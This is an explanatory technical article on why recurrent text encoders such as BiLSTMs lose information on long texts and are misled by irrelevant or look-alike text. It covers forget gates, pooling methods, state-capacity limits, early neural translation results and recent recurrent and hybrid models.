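# Why recurrent text encoders fail on long texts and are distracted by irrelevant text

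## How a recurrent encoder reads a text

A recurrent encoder is a neural network that reads a text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Another network then uses the state for a task such as classifying the text by topic or translating it. In the mid-2010s the usual choice of encoder was the BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory), which had two persistent weaknesses. It lost information in long texts, and irrelevant words around the relevant ones could cause errors. Either weakness could come from the recurrence itself, the training, or the way the output is computed from the states.

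### Words, states and training

A network computes with numbers, so each word must first become a vector. The simplest scheme gives every word in the dictionary its own place in a vector, with a 1 in that place and 0 everywhere else. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that such vectors are as long as the dictionary and that any two of them are exactly √2 apart, so "cat" is no nearer to "kitten" than to "parliament". Word vectors, or embeddings, are much shorter, usually between 100 and 1,000 numbers. A separate training procedure adjusts them until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

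Write $x_t$ for the vector of the $t$-th word in a text of $n$ words. The simplest recurrent network computes

$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after word $t$, and $h_0$ is zero. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, collectively the weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes each component into a limited range. The same weights serve at word 3 and at word 300, which is why the network accepts a text of any length. The price is that the entire old state goes through $U$ and $\sigma$ again at every word.

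Training computes a loss, which measures how wrong the output was, and then a gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The gradient computation runs backwards from the last word to the first, multiplying the signal by another factor at each step. If most of those factors are below one, hardly any signal reaches the early words, a problem called the vanishing gradient.

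### The LSTM and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the LSTM against that problem. It carries a second vector from word to word, the cell state $c_t$, and updates it by addition instead of pushing it through a matrix. The form now in common use is

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
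o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The forget gate sets what fraction of each component of the old cell state to keep. The input gate sets how much of the candidate content to write. The output gate sets how much of the cell to pass on as the hidden state, which is the part the rest of the system can use. In the Stanford lecture *LSTM RNNs and Neural Machine Translation*, Hashimoto compares the cell to a computer's working memory, with gates for erasing, writing and reading. If a component's forget gate is 1 and its input gate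 is 0 at every word, its value never changes.

The gates depend only on the current word and the previous hidden state. But whether a word is worth storing often depends on later text, or on a question the encoder never receives, so the gates are often computed without the information needed to decide what to store.

The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, so its cell only accumulated, $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the input gate to protect the stored contents "from perturbation by irrelevant inputs", so resistance to distraction was an aim from the start. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) added the forget gate because, on a continuous stream with no marked endings, the cell state could grow without limit until the network broke down. The gate let the network learn when to reset itself.

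An encoder that starts every text from an empty state is less prone to that problem, but the forget gate seems to matter more generally. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants, each with one change, in 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate and the output squashing function were the most critical components. The tasks were speech, handwriting and polyphonic music, so this is only indirect evidence about encoders that read words.

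Lecturers' rules of thumb for how far back the memory reaches in practice differ by a fair margin. Hashimoto gives about 100 steps for an LSTM and about 7 for the simple network, while Hanada gives several hundred for an LSTM and about ten for the simple network. Still, an ordinary film review runs to more than 200 words, which is already around the LSTM's limit.

### Reading in both directions

A forward LSTM's state at a given word covers only the words up to that point. In Hashimoto's example, "the movie was terribly exciting !", the meaning seems negative up to "terribly", and then "exciting" makes it positive. The state at "terribly" can't reflect this change because the network hasn't read "exciting" yet.

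The BiLSTM adds a second LSTM with weights of its own, which reads from the last word to the first. At each word the encoder joins the two hidden states end to end:

$$h_t = [\overrightarrow{h}_t \,;\, \overleftarrow{h}_t]$$

The joined state at "terribly" therefore has context from both sides. The method needs the whole text in advance, so it works for encoding an existing text but not for predicting the next word.

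### From many states to one vector

A BiLSTM produces as many joined states as the text has words, and most tasks need a single vector $s$ of fixed length. Final-state encoding takes the last state of each reading direction, which for the backward LSTM is the state at the first word:

$$s = [\overrightarrow{h}_n \,;\, \overleftarrow{h}_1]$$

Pooling draws on the states at all the words instead. Mean pooling averages them, and max pooling takes, for each component $k$ separately, the largest value that occurs anywhere in the text:

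$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t \qquad\qquad s^{k} = \max_{1 \le t \le n} h_t^{k}$$

Attention computes a weighted sum. The weight of each word depends on how well its state matches a query vector $q$, as measured by their inner product:

$$a_t = q \cdot h_t \qquad\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{e^{a_1} + \dots + e^{a_n}} \qquad\qquad s = \alpha_1 h_1 + \dots + \alpha_n h_n$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. In the version that *Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) describes as the most widely used for text classification, training fixes one $q$ for all texts. The paper also proposes max-attention, which derives $q$ from each text.

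To see the difference, take one component of the forward half of the state and suppose that its values over the six tokens of Hashimoto's sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. Suppose also that attention gives the tokens weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.10. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Method | States that enter the output | Result for this component |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state encoding | Forward state at "!", backward state at "the" | 0.40 |
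| Mean pooling | All six joined states, one sixth each | 0.23 |
| Max pooling | For each component, the state with the largest value; here the one at "exciting" | 0.90 |
| Attention | All six joined states, unequally weighted | 0.56 |

With final-state encoding, the word "exciting" affects the output only through what later states retain of it. The forward LSTM reads one more token after that word and the backward LSTM reads four, which is harmless in a sentence this short. For a word in the middle of a 400-word review, each LSTM reads about 200 more tokens. Pooling, by contrast, uses the state at that word directly.

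### Four tasks

Text classification, which assigns a text to one of several classes, is one of four tasks that recur in the experiments on long and padded texts. Maini and colleagues used four collections: IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews, both classified as positive or negative, Yahoo! answers in ten topics, and Amazon reviews in twenty product categories. They kept only texts of more than 100 words. The average length in the four collections ranges from 186 to 240 words, and the longest text has 2,470.

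In translation, the encoder reads a sentence in one language, and a second network, the decoder, produces the sentence in another, word by word. Hashimoto's example is the French "il m'a entarté", which becomes "he hit me with a pie". In early systems, the decoder's only information about the source sentence was the encoder's final state, and Hashimoto calls this the bottleneck. Attention relieves the bottleneck by weighting the source words, with the decoder's current state as the query, so the weights change from one output word to the next.

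Sentence-pair inference is the task of labeling the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "Two women are embracing while holding packages" entails "Two women are holding packages." In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained encoders on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs. The same encoder processes each sentence separately, producing vectors $u$ and $v$. A classifier then receives $u$, $v$, their component-by-component product and the absolute difference $|u - v|$.

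The comparison by Conneau and colleagues is also an early measurement of how much the choice of output method matters. A BiLSTM with max pooling labelled 84.5% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for the same BiLSTM with attention (using four query vectors) and 78.2% with mean pooling. Final-state encoding reached 80.9%, but with a GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM, so that figure does not isolate the effect of the output method as cleanly. When Conneau and colleagues reused the trained encoders on other tasks, max pooling still did best, averaging 85.2%, but mean pooling (83.1%) now beat attention (82.1%). They suspect that attention fits the peculiarities of the training data too closely. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), which reports a competition on sentence-pair inference, found that BiLSTMs with max pooling or attention were both popular and effective among the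 entrants. Since max and mean pooling differed by six points on the same kind of states, some failures of a BiLSTM may come from the output method rather than from recurrence.

In reading comprehension, the system receives a passage and a question and must return the answer, usually as a stretch of words copied from the passage. The question determines which words matter, and even in an unaltered passage, most of the text is irrelevant to any one question.

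### Three kinds of added material

Experimenters alter these tasks in ways that look similar but test different things. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1911" and the question is when the museum opened.

Unrelated text, such as "Basalt is a volcanic rock," has nothing to do with the task. Maini and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences to film reviews, reasoning that statements of fact should not change a review's sentiment. Such padding puts more words between the useful ones and the end of the text, and it can move them away from the beginning or the end. It therefore tests both the memory and the output method.

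A look-alike distractor, such as "The theatre opened in 1954," shares words with the question but does not answer it. Even a system with perfect memory can be misled by one if it finds answers by matching words, so this kind of failure need not come from recurrence.

Corrupted input damages the words themselves, as in "The musuem opend in 1911". A misspelt word may have no word vector, so problems can arise before the first recurrent step. Results on typing errors therefore provide little evidence about the effects of padding.

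It also matters whether the disturbance appears in the training data. If a network trained only on unpadded texts fails on padded ones, the cause may simply be that padding is unfamiliar. If it still fails after training on padded texts, unfamiliarity does not fully explain the failure.

### Where recurrent encoders stand now

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. Hanada recounts that in 2017 the paper *Attention Is All You Need* showed that performance could improve without the recurrent part. The resulting design, the transformer, lets words exchange information through attention alone. Hashimoto shows how quickly the field changed by counting mentions in the reports of WMT, an annual translation competition. "RNN", for recurrent neural network, appears 44 times in 2016, when such systems won, but only 7 times in 2019, when "Transformer" appears 105 times. The change happened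 partly because transformers train faster. A recurrent network cannot compute its state at word 300 before its state at word 299, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once.

Transformers pay for this with storage that grows with the text and computation that grows with the square of its length. State-space models return to a state of fixed size. In Mamba-2, a well-known example, the update as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write it is

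$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, plays much the same role as the forget gate, but it depends only on the current word, and no squashing function acts on the old state. The update is therefore linear in the state, which allows fast parallel training.

Few of the largest models rely on a recurrent state alone. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 model releases and finds no hybrids among the 6 from 2022 and 2023, but 17 among the 27 from 2026 up to late September. It counts any mixture of mechanisms as a hybrid, including some with no recurrent state. Of the eleven leading open-weight models it lists, five contain recurrent layers. Four of those five, including Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3, use three recurrent layers for every attention layer. All eleven retain some form of attention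 that can retrieve individual earlier words, which a recurrent state alone does not store separately.

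## Packing a text of any length into a state of fixed size

If a recurrent encoder's state has 1,000 values after ten words, it still has 1,000 after a thousand words. Every new word has to share that space with all the earlier ones, so at some length the encoder must lose detail. Researchers used this argument in 2014 to explain why the first neural translation systems did badly on long sentences. The argument is plainly correct for long enough texts, but it is much less clear that encoders run out of space anywhere near the 30 or 40 words at which those systems began to do badly.

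### Counting what a state can hold

Suppose a state has $d$ values and each value carries $b$ bits, meaning that it can take $2^b$ distinguishable levels. The state then has at most $2^{bd}$ different settings. A vocabulary of $V$ words allows $V^n$ different texts of $n$ words. Once there are more texts than settings, at least two texts must end in the same state, and nothing that works from the state alone can tell them apart. This happens when $n$ exceeds

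$$n^* = \frac{b\,d}{\log_2 V}$$

One of the 2014 translation systems had a state of 1,000 values and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, so each word needs about 14.9 bits. If the network could use all 32 bits with which a computer usually stores a number, the limit would be about 2,150 words. With three usable bits per value it would be about 200 words, and with one bit, 67. An efficient code could fit in more, because real sentences are far more predictable than random strings of words.

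The hard limit therefore does not explain failures at 30 words unless the network uses its values very coarsely. It may well do so, because the encoder has to update its code one word at a time, and another network has to read it correctly despite small errors in the values. The practical limit depends on how much capacity a trained network manages to use, which only experiments can show.

How much information the state must hold also depends on the task. A film review's sentiment is a single bit, so an encoder could discard nearly everything else and still classify the review correctly. A translation needs almost every word of the source, so it tests the state's capacity much more severely.

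### Translation quality by sentence length

In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained a GRU encoder with 1,000 hidden units and a GRU decoder to translate English into French. They trained only on pairs in which both sentences had at most 30 words. The vocabulary covered the 30,000 most frequent words of each language, and one "unknown" symbol replaced all others. They scored the output with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For comparison, they ran Moses, an older phrase-based system that translates short stretches of text using a stored table of phrases and never compresses the sentence into one vector.

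The network translated short sentences fairly well, but its score fell markedly as sentences got longer, whereas Moses tended to score higher on longer sentences. One test sentence was about reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The network's French translation was about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection business. The translation is grammatical and keeps a few of the original themes in distorted form, but it loses most of the content.

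Cho and colleagues called limited capacity the most obvious explanation, and suggested that the network may "sacrifice" some topics of a sentence to remember others. Their results are also consistent with two other explanations. The test scores below show how much performance depended on unknown words.

| Test sentences | Recurrent network | Moses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.92 | 33.30 | 19.4 |
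| 10–20 words | 20.99 | 32.00 | 11.0 |
| No unknown words | 23.45 | 35.63 | 12.2 |
| 10–20 words, no unknown words | 27.03 | 35.40 | 8.4 |

Leaving out sentences with unknown words narrows the gap almost as much as keeping only sentences of 10 to 20 words. The two filters overlap, since a longer sentence is more likely to contain an unknown word. So some of the apparent effect of length is probably due to unknown words.

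The other explanation, which Cho and colleagues suggested tentatively, is that the decoder is at fault. They had also paired the same decoder with a quite different encoder, which merges neighbouring words step by step into larger units, and the scores fell with length in much the same way. But both encoders produced a single vector of fixed size, so the vector's limited capacity could explain the shared decline equally well.

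Splitting long sentences into shorter segments should help if length is the problem. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) used the same trained network to translate each segment separately, then joined the results. Their algorithm chose the cuts at which the network was most confident, with a penalty for very short segments. The confidence measure combined the probability of the translation given the segment with the probability of the segment given the translation, which came from a second network trained in the opposite direction.

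Splitting raised the test score from 13.92 to 20.86, and quality no longer dropped for sentences of more than 30 words. Splitting at random places still raised the score to 16.60. The score rose even though translating the pieces separately did some damage to fluency and punctuation.

The gain is hard to interpret because splitting changes several things. Each segment puts less into the vector, falls within the range of lengths seen in training, and contains fewer unknown words. The gain was 3.0 points on test sentences without unknown words, compared with 6.9 on the full set. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues noted that a network might do badly on long sentences because training collections contain few of them.

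### Attention, training length and word order

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed the single vector in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder, a bidirectional GRU network, joined its forward and backward states at each word, and attention gave the decoder access to all of these joined states. A 50-word sentence therefore gives the decoder 50 states of 2,000 values each, or 100,000 values, compared with 1,000 from the plain encoder.

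The plain system and the attention system were each trained twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, so the effect of attention can be roughly separated from that of training length.

| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all test sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Plain | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
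| Attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |

On sentences without unknown words, training on longer sentences raised each system's score by about 2.6 points, while adding attention raised it by a little over 7 at either training length. The plain system's score dropped steeply as sentences got longer. The attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no drop, even on sentences of 50 words or more.

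This is the best evidence from the early translation work for the capacity argument. It also shows that too little training on long sentences was part of the problem, because the plain system improved when trained on longer sentences while its vector stayed the same size. The 7 points also reflect more than capacity, because the attention system's encoder read in both directions and attention gives the training signal a short route to every source word.

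In two examples from Bahdanau and colleagues, the plain system went wrong towards the end of the sentence. One sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The system translated the first half correctly and then wrote "based on his state of health". In the other example, the meaning began to drift after about 30 words. These mistakes are a little odd for an encoder that has run out of room, because it read the start of the sentence first and might be expected to lose more of it. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that some of the trouble arose in the decoder as its output grew longer.

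*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), from Google, challenged the capacity argument more directly. Its system used no attention. The encoder was a stack of four LSTMs with a combined state of 8,000 values, and the training data included some sentences of more than 100 words. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised the test score from 25.9 to 30.6. The reversed system did much better on long sentences than the unreversed one and, to the researchers' surprise, had little difficulty with them.

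Reversal changes how far each source word is from its translation, but not the words themselves or the size of the state. Suppose the source words a, b, c translate as A, B, C. In the order a b c A B C, each word is three steps from its translation. In the order c b a A B C, a is one step away, b is three and c is five. The average is still three, but the network now has some very short links to start learning from. Sutskever and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they believe these short links made training easier.

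Whatever the reason, an encoder that gains almost five points from a change of word order was not using its full capacity before. A decline with length is therefore not enough to show how much a state of a given size can hold. The result does not refute the capacity argument, since the encoder's state had 8,000 values, eight times as many as Cho and colleagues used.

Long sentences can also cause trouble for systems that don't compress a text into a single vector. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained an attention system on about 386 million English words with their Spanish translations. It split rare words into subword tokens, which largely removes the problem of unknown words. The system beat a phrase-based system overall, by 31.1 to 28.4, but lost to it on sentences of 60 tokens or more. Beyond 80 tokens its quality was far worse because its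 translations were too short, with a length ratio of 0.859.

*Modeling Source Syntax for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that systems with attention also do worse on sentences of more than 50 words. The size of one vector cannot explain this, since the decoder had access to a state for every source token. The paper attributes the weakness to the exclusion of such sentences from training and to the systems' tendency to stop early. The 2014 systems without attention could have had the same faults, and if so, the fixed size of the vector did not cause all of their decline with length.

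### What a sentence vector retains

Translation scores mix the encoder's losses with the decoder's mistakes. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, looked at the vector itself. They trained an LSTM encoder and decoder on a million Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words, with the task of reproducing the input sentence. Then they set the decoder aside and trained small classifiers, often called probes, to answer three questions from the encoder's final state:

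- How long was the sentence? (eight ranges of length; always naming the most common one gives 20.1%)
- Did a given word occur in it? (50% by guessing)
- Which of two given words came first? (50% by guessing)

They repeated this for vectors of 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 values, and for a simple alternative that averages the word vectors without recurrence.

When the LSTM vectors had enough values, a probe could identify the sentence's length from them in 82% to 87% of cases. Accuracy at telling which of two words came first rose with vector size, reaching 91% with 1,000 values, although 500 were nearly as good. The simple average ignores word order, yet a probe using it still scored 70% on this test. Most of that accuracy came from the fact that some English words usually precede others, and a probe given only the two words did almost as well.

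The probes for word identity are the most relevant to capacity. Their accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as sentences got longer, as the capacity argument predicts, but it fell for the simple averages too, so at least this kind of loss does not require recurrence. Any method that puts more words into the same number of values seems to suffer from it.

In the LSTMs, accuracy appeared to fall more slowly in the smaller vectors as sentences got longer, although a larger vector should hold up better on long sentences. This may be partly because smaller vectors generally started from a lower accuracy and had less room to fall. Word-identity accuracy peaked at 750 values and was lower at 1,000, even though the full system kept getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suspect that the larger decoder had become so good at predicting plausible English that the encoder no longer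 needed to record every word.

They also shuffled the words of each sentence and fed the result to the same encoders. The LSTM probes did about as well as before, but the decoder's BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2 in the system with 1,000 values. Apparently the encoder stored ordinary sentences in much the same way as random ones and left the regularities of English to the decoder, although exploiting them in the encoder could have saved space.

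These experiments measure what the encoder learned to store, which may be less than it could have stored. Measuring its actual limit requires a task that can be solved only by storing the whole text, because none of the text can be guessed.

### Recall with a state of fixed size

Associative recall is such a task. The network reads a list of key-value pairs, such as "K7 is blue, K2 is red", and must then give the value for one of the keys. If the values are random, the network can't use knowledge of language to infer a value missing from its state.

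The task suits the newer recurrent models, in which the state is often a matrix $S_t$ instead of a single vector. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, give the simplest update rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $k_t$ is a key vector and $v_t$ a value vector, and the network reads the memory by multiplying the state by a query vector. If the query equals the key of pair $j$, the result after $n$ pairs is

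$$S_n k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the desired value. The sum is interference from all the other pairs, and it is guaranteed to be zero only if the keys are at right angles to one another. At most $d$ keys with $d$ components can meet that condition, so some interference is unavoidable beyond $d$ pairs, and it grows gradually. The network can often still pick the right answer while the interference is small, so this kind of capacity limit should make accuracy decline gradually rather than collapse at pair $d+1$.

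Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested several recurrent designs with 1,024 state values each, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet subtracts the value currently stored under a key before writing a new one. They ran both models with and without a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it and adds nothing to the recurrent state. The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing a value from the list scores about 0.07.

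| Design, all with 1,024 state values | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet with convolution | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mamba-2 with convolution | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gated DeltaNet without convolution | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Mamba-2 without convolution | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Three of the four designs had perfect recall with 8 pairs, and recall then declined as the list got longer, as the capacity argument predicts. In a more important test, Boesch and Wee made the networks four times as wide, which multiplied the state by 16, and every design then solved every setting. Wider networks also have more weights, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of state size. But it varies the state while keeping the text the same, unlike the comparisons of translation quality by sentence length.

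At the same time, 32-pair recall ranged from 0.15 to 0.98 with the same number of state values. Training mattered too. A larger learning rate, meaning larger steps in adjusting the weights, raised Gated DeltaNet without the convolution from 0.52 to 0.87. The official version of Mamba-2 reached 0.87 where the simplified copy in the table reached 0.59, and 0.96 after similar tuning. So the number of values sets a ceiling, but the design and the training decide how close a network gets to it. (Both designs, even with the convolution, also dropped to chance on a mere four pairs when a run of distractors stood between the pairs and the question, a failure that capacity cannot explain.)

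These networks have only about 29,000 weights, and none of them is an LSTM, so their exact scores are weak evidence about how a BiLSTM reads film reviews. The more general finding, that the same number of values can hold very different amounts of information, probably still applies, since the earlier 2014 result with reversed sentences also supports it.

### When attention layers share the work

Another test is to remove part of a trained large language model's state and see what the model loses. Nazari and Rusch did this with Gated DeltaNet at 1.3 billion weights and with Qwen3.5 9B, which combines recurrent layers with some attention layers. They halved the recurrent state by deleting half the components of the keys and queries, and then briefly retrained the models. They tested recall by hiding a fact in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asking the models for it, which is called a needle-in-a-haystack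 test.

The purely recurrent model's score fell from 81.3 to 61.9, while the hybrid scored 100 both before and after. A perfect score could hide a small loss, but the hybrid also barely changed on RULER, a broader set of long-text tests (93.9 to 93.6), where the recurrent model fell from 38.8 to 27.5. The hybrid is about seven times as large as the recurrent model, so attention may not be the only reason its scores held steady. Attention is still the most natural explanation, because attention layers can retrieve earlier tokens without the recurrent state.

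The same cut did little harm to the recurrent model's ordinary language skills, lowering its average on a set of short general tests from 59.4 to 58.0. This fits another finding by Nazari and Rusch, that trained states concentrate most of their content in a few directions and leave much of their nominal capacity unused. Half the state was nearly unnecessary for predicting the next word, but clearly necessary for retrieving a particular fact from a long text. The capacity a model needs depends heavily on the task. For example, producing a sentiment label takes far less than producing a translation.

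Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, compared recurrent and hybrid models more evenly. All had 1.3 billion weights, the same training data and the same size of recurrent state. The hybrids' attention layers could look back only over a window of about 2,000 tokens. The results for Gated DeltaNet, in percent correct, show both what attention adds and where it stops:

| Test | Text length in tokens | Recurrent only | Hybrid |
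|---|---|---|---|
| Six realistic recall tasks, average | up to 2,000 | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| One hidden fact, simplest version | 2,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The same | 4,000 | 100.0 | 47.2 |
| The same | 8,000 | 97.6 | 22.4 |

On texts that fit within its window, the hybrid did far better than the purely recurrent model on the realistic tasks, but on longer texts it did much worse on the simplest test. It scored close to 50% on that test at 4,000 tokens and close to 25% at 8,000. Its 2,000-token window covers half of the shorter text and a quarter of the longer one, so these scores suggest that it found the fact only when the fact lay inside the window. The five other hybrids scored between 49% and 55% at 4,000 tokens and between 23% and 27% at 8,000.

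The recurrent-only model shows that a state of this size can carry the fact across 8,000 tokens. The hybrid's recurrent layers seem never to have learned this, presumably because attention made it unnecessary for most of the training. However, the hybrid Gated DeltaNet was still ahead, by 44.8 to 27.8, at 4,000 tokens when the text contained several similar facts under different keys.

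## Loss of stored information with distance

An LSTM can lose an early word even if its state has free capacity. At every new word, the forget gate multiplies the old cell state by a number below 1, so the stored information shrinks each time. The closer the gate values stay to 1, the more information survives. After 200 words, small differences in gate values lead to large differences in how much remains.

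### The forget-gate calculation

Applying the LSTM's update rule over and over gives the final cell state as a sum with one term per word:

$$c_n = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \left( f_{s+1} \odot f_{s+2} \odot \dots \odot f_n \right) \odot i_s \odot g_s$$

The network writes the product $i_s \odot g_s$ at word $s$, and every later forget gate multiplies it. If a component's gate has the same value $f$ at each of the next $k$ words, a fraction $f^k$ of the written value remains.

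| Forget gate | Words until half remains | Left after 50 words | Left after 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.97 | 23 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 61% | 13% |
| 0.9965 | 198 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 95% | 82% |

Keeping half of a value after 200 words requires a gate of $0.5^{1/200}$, or about 0.9965, at each word. The gate is a logistic function of a weighted sum, which must be about 5.7 to produce a gate that high. A sum of zero produces a gate of 0.5, which halves the stored value at every word. A single low gate also causes a lasting loss. After 199 gates of 0.999 and one of 0.1, only 8% of the value remains.

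A large weight further on could scale a small value up again, but later words also write to the same component, which makes the original value harder to recover. Suppose each word writes a value of about 1 with a random sign. With a gate of 0.99, after 200 more words the first word contributes 0.13, while the later words together typically contribute about 7. With a gate of exactly 1, the figures are 1 and 14, which is a better ratio, but the first word is still hard to make out. Gates near 1 therefore help much more if the input gate also stays nearly closed for that component.

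The calculation ignores that the hidden state feeds into the candidate content, so a trained network could restore a fading value by writing it again. The calculation also covers only one reading direction, so a BiLSTM with final-state encoding loses the most information about words in the middle of a text.

### A proof of short memory

*Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that LSTMs have short memory in the sense used in time series statistics. A series whose statistics do not change over time has long memory if the covariance $\gamma(k)$ between values $k$ steps apart has an infinite sum over all $k$, and short memory if the sum is finite.

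The proof concerns a network without outside input, because long-range patterns in a text would carry over into the output and obscure the network's own memory. At each step the network receives its previous output, which includes fresh random noise. Write $\mathcal{M}(z)$ for the result of one step, before the noise, when the output and state together are $z$. If there are numbers $a < 1$ and $b$ such that

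$$\lVert \mathcal{M}(z) \rVert \le a \lVert z \rVert + b$$

for every $z$, then the influence of the past dies out exponentially and the series has short memory. For an LSTM, the main requirement is that the forget gate never exceeds some fixed $a < 1$. (The proof also assumes inputs between −1 and 1, a bounded output, and noise that can take any value and has finite variance.)

The assumption about the gates holds for practically every LSTM. The logistic function never quite reaches 1, so any LSTM with finite weights and bounded inputs has such an $a$. But $a$ could be 0.9999, and a stored number would then take about 6,900 words to halve. The theorem therefore doesn't give a length at which the loss starts to matter, and it doesn't rule out that training brings the gates as close to 1 as a task requires.

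"Long" and "short" here describe the shape of the decline. Zhao and colleagues give a second definition for networks that do read outside input: memory is long if the weight of the input $k$ steps back falls only as $k^{-d-1}$, with $d$ between 0 and 0.5. They show that an LSTM with constant gates does not meet this definition, because its weights fall exponentially. Yet with $d = 0.4$, the weight in a long memory drops to 0.06% of its one-step value after 200 steps, while an LSTM with a gate of 0.9965 still has half. The LSTM's weight becomes the smaller of the two only after about 3,200 words, which is longer than any text in the four classification collections of Maini and colleagues.

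Experiments with slower forgetting support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues added a power-law filter to the LSTM and found no clear advantage over the ordinary LSTM on four forecasting tasks, although they suspect this was because the modified network was harder to train. *Slower is Better* (Chien, Turek and colleagues, 2021) replaced the forget gate with one that makes a stored value decay as $(k+1)^{-p}$ after $k$ steps. With $p = 0.3$, about 20% of the value remains after 200 steps, compared with 0.2% for a constant gate of 0.97.

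The modified network learned to reproduce ten symbols after delays of 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. At the two shorter delays, it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM whose forget gates started at high values chosen to suit the delay. For a delay of 200, half of those gates started above 0.993. The ordinary LSTM apparently learned the task too, so exponential decay did not prevent it from retaining information for several hundred steps.

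### Gates in trained networks

How close to 1 the gates come in practice is a question for measurement. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, described each component, or unit, of the cell by a timescale

$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

which is the number of words after which a stored value has shrunk to about 37%. A gate of 0.99 has a timescale of about 100 words. They trained an LSTM language model, which predicts the next word from the words before it, on newspaper text and computed $T$ from each unit's average forget gate. Most timescales were very short and a few were much longer. The curve that fitted best implies that only about 1% of the units had timescales above 20 words, though the tail of a fitted curve is a rough guide.

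*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) found a similar pattern by comparing a network's activations on texts with different beginnings and the same continuation. It measured how long the difference in each unit's activation lasted, which is the unit's timescale. Of 635 units in a word-level LSTM, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and only about 13% over 7 words.

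The statistical dependence between words in natural text falls roughly as a power of their distance. A mixture of fast and slow units can follow such a curve over a wide range, because a sum of many exponentials with different rates can approximate a power law. But training does not necessarily find the best mixture. Mahto and colleagues fixed the gate biases in one layer of an LSTM so that 80% of its units had timescales below 20 words and the rest ranged up to the thousands. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, fell from 61.4 with an ordinary LSTM to 59.7. It fell from about 2,250 to 2,100 for words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text, but did not improve for the most common words. The ordinary LSTM had evidently been losing some information useful for predicting rare words, even though its architecture did not make this loss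 unavoidable.

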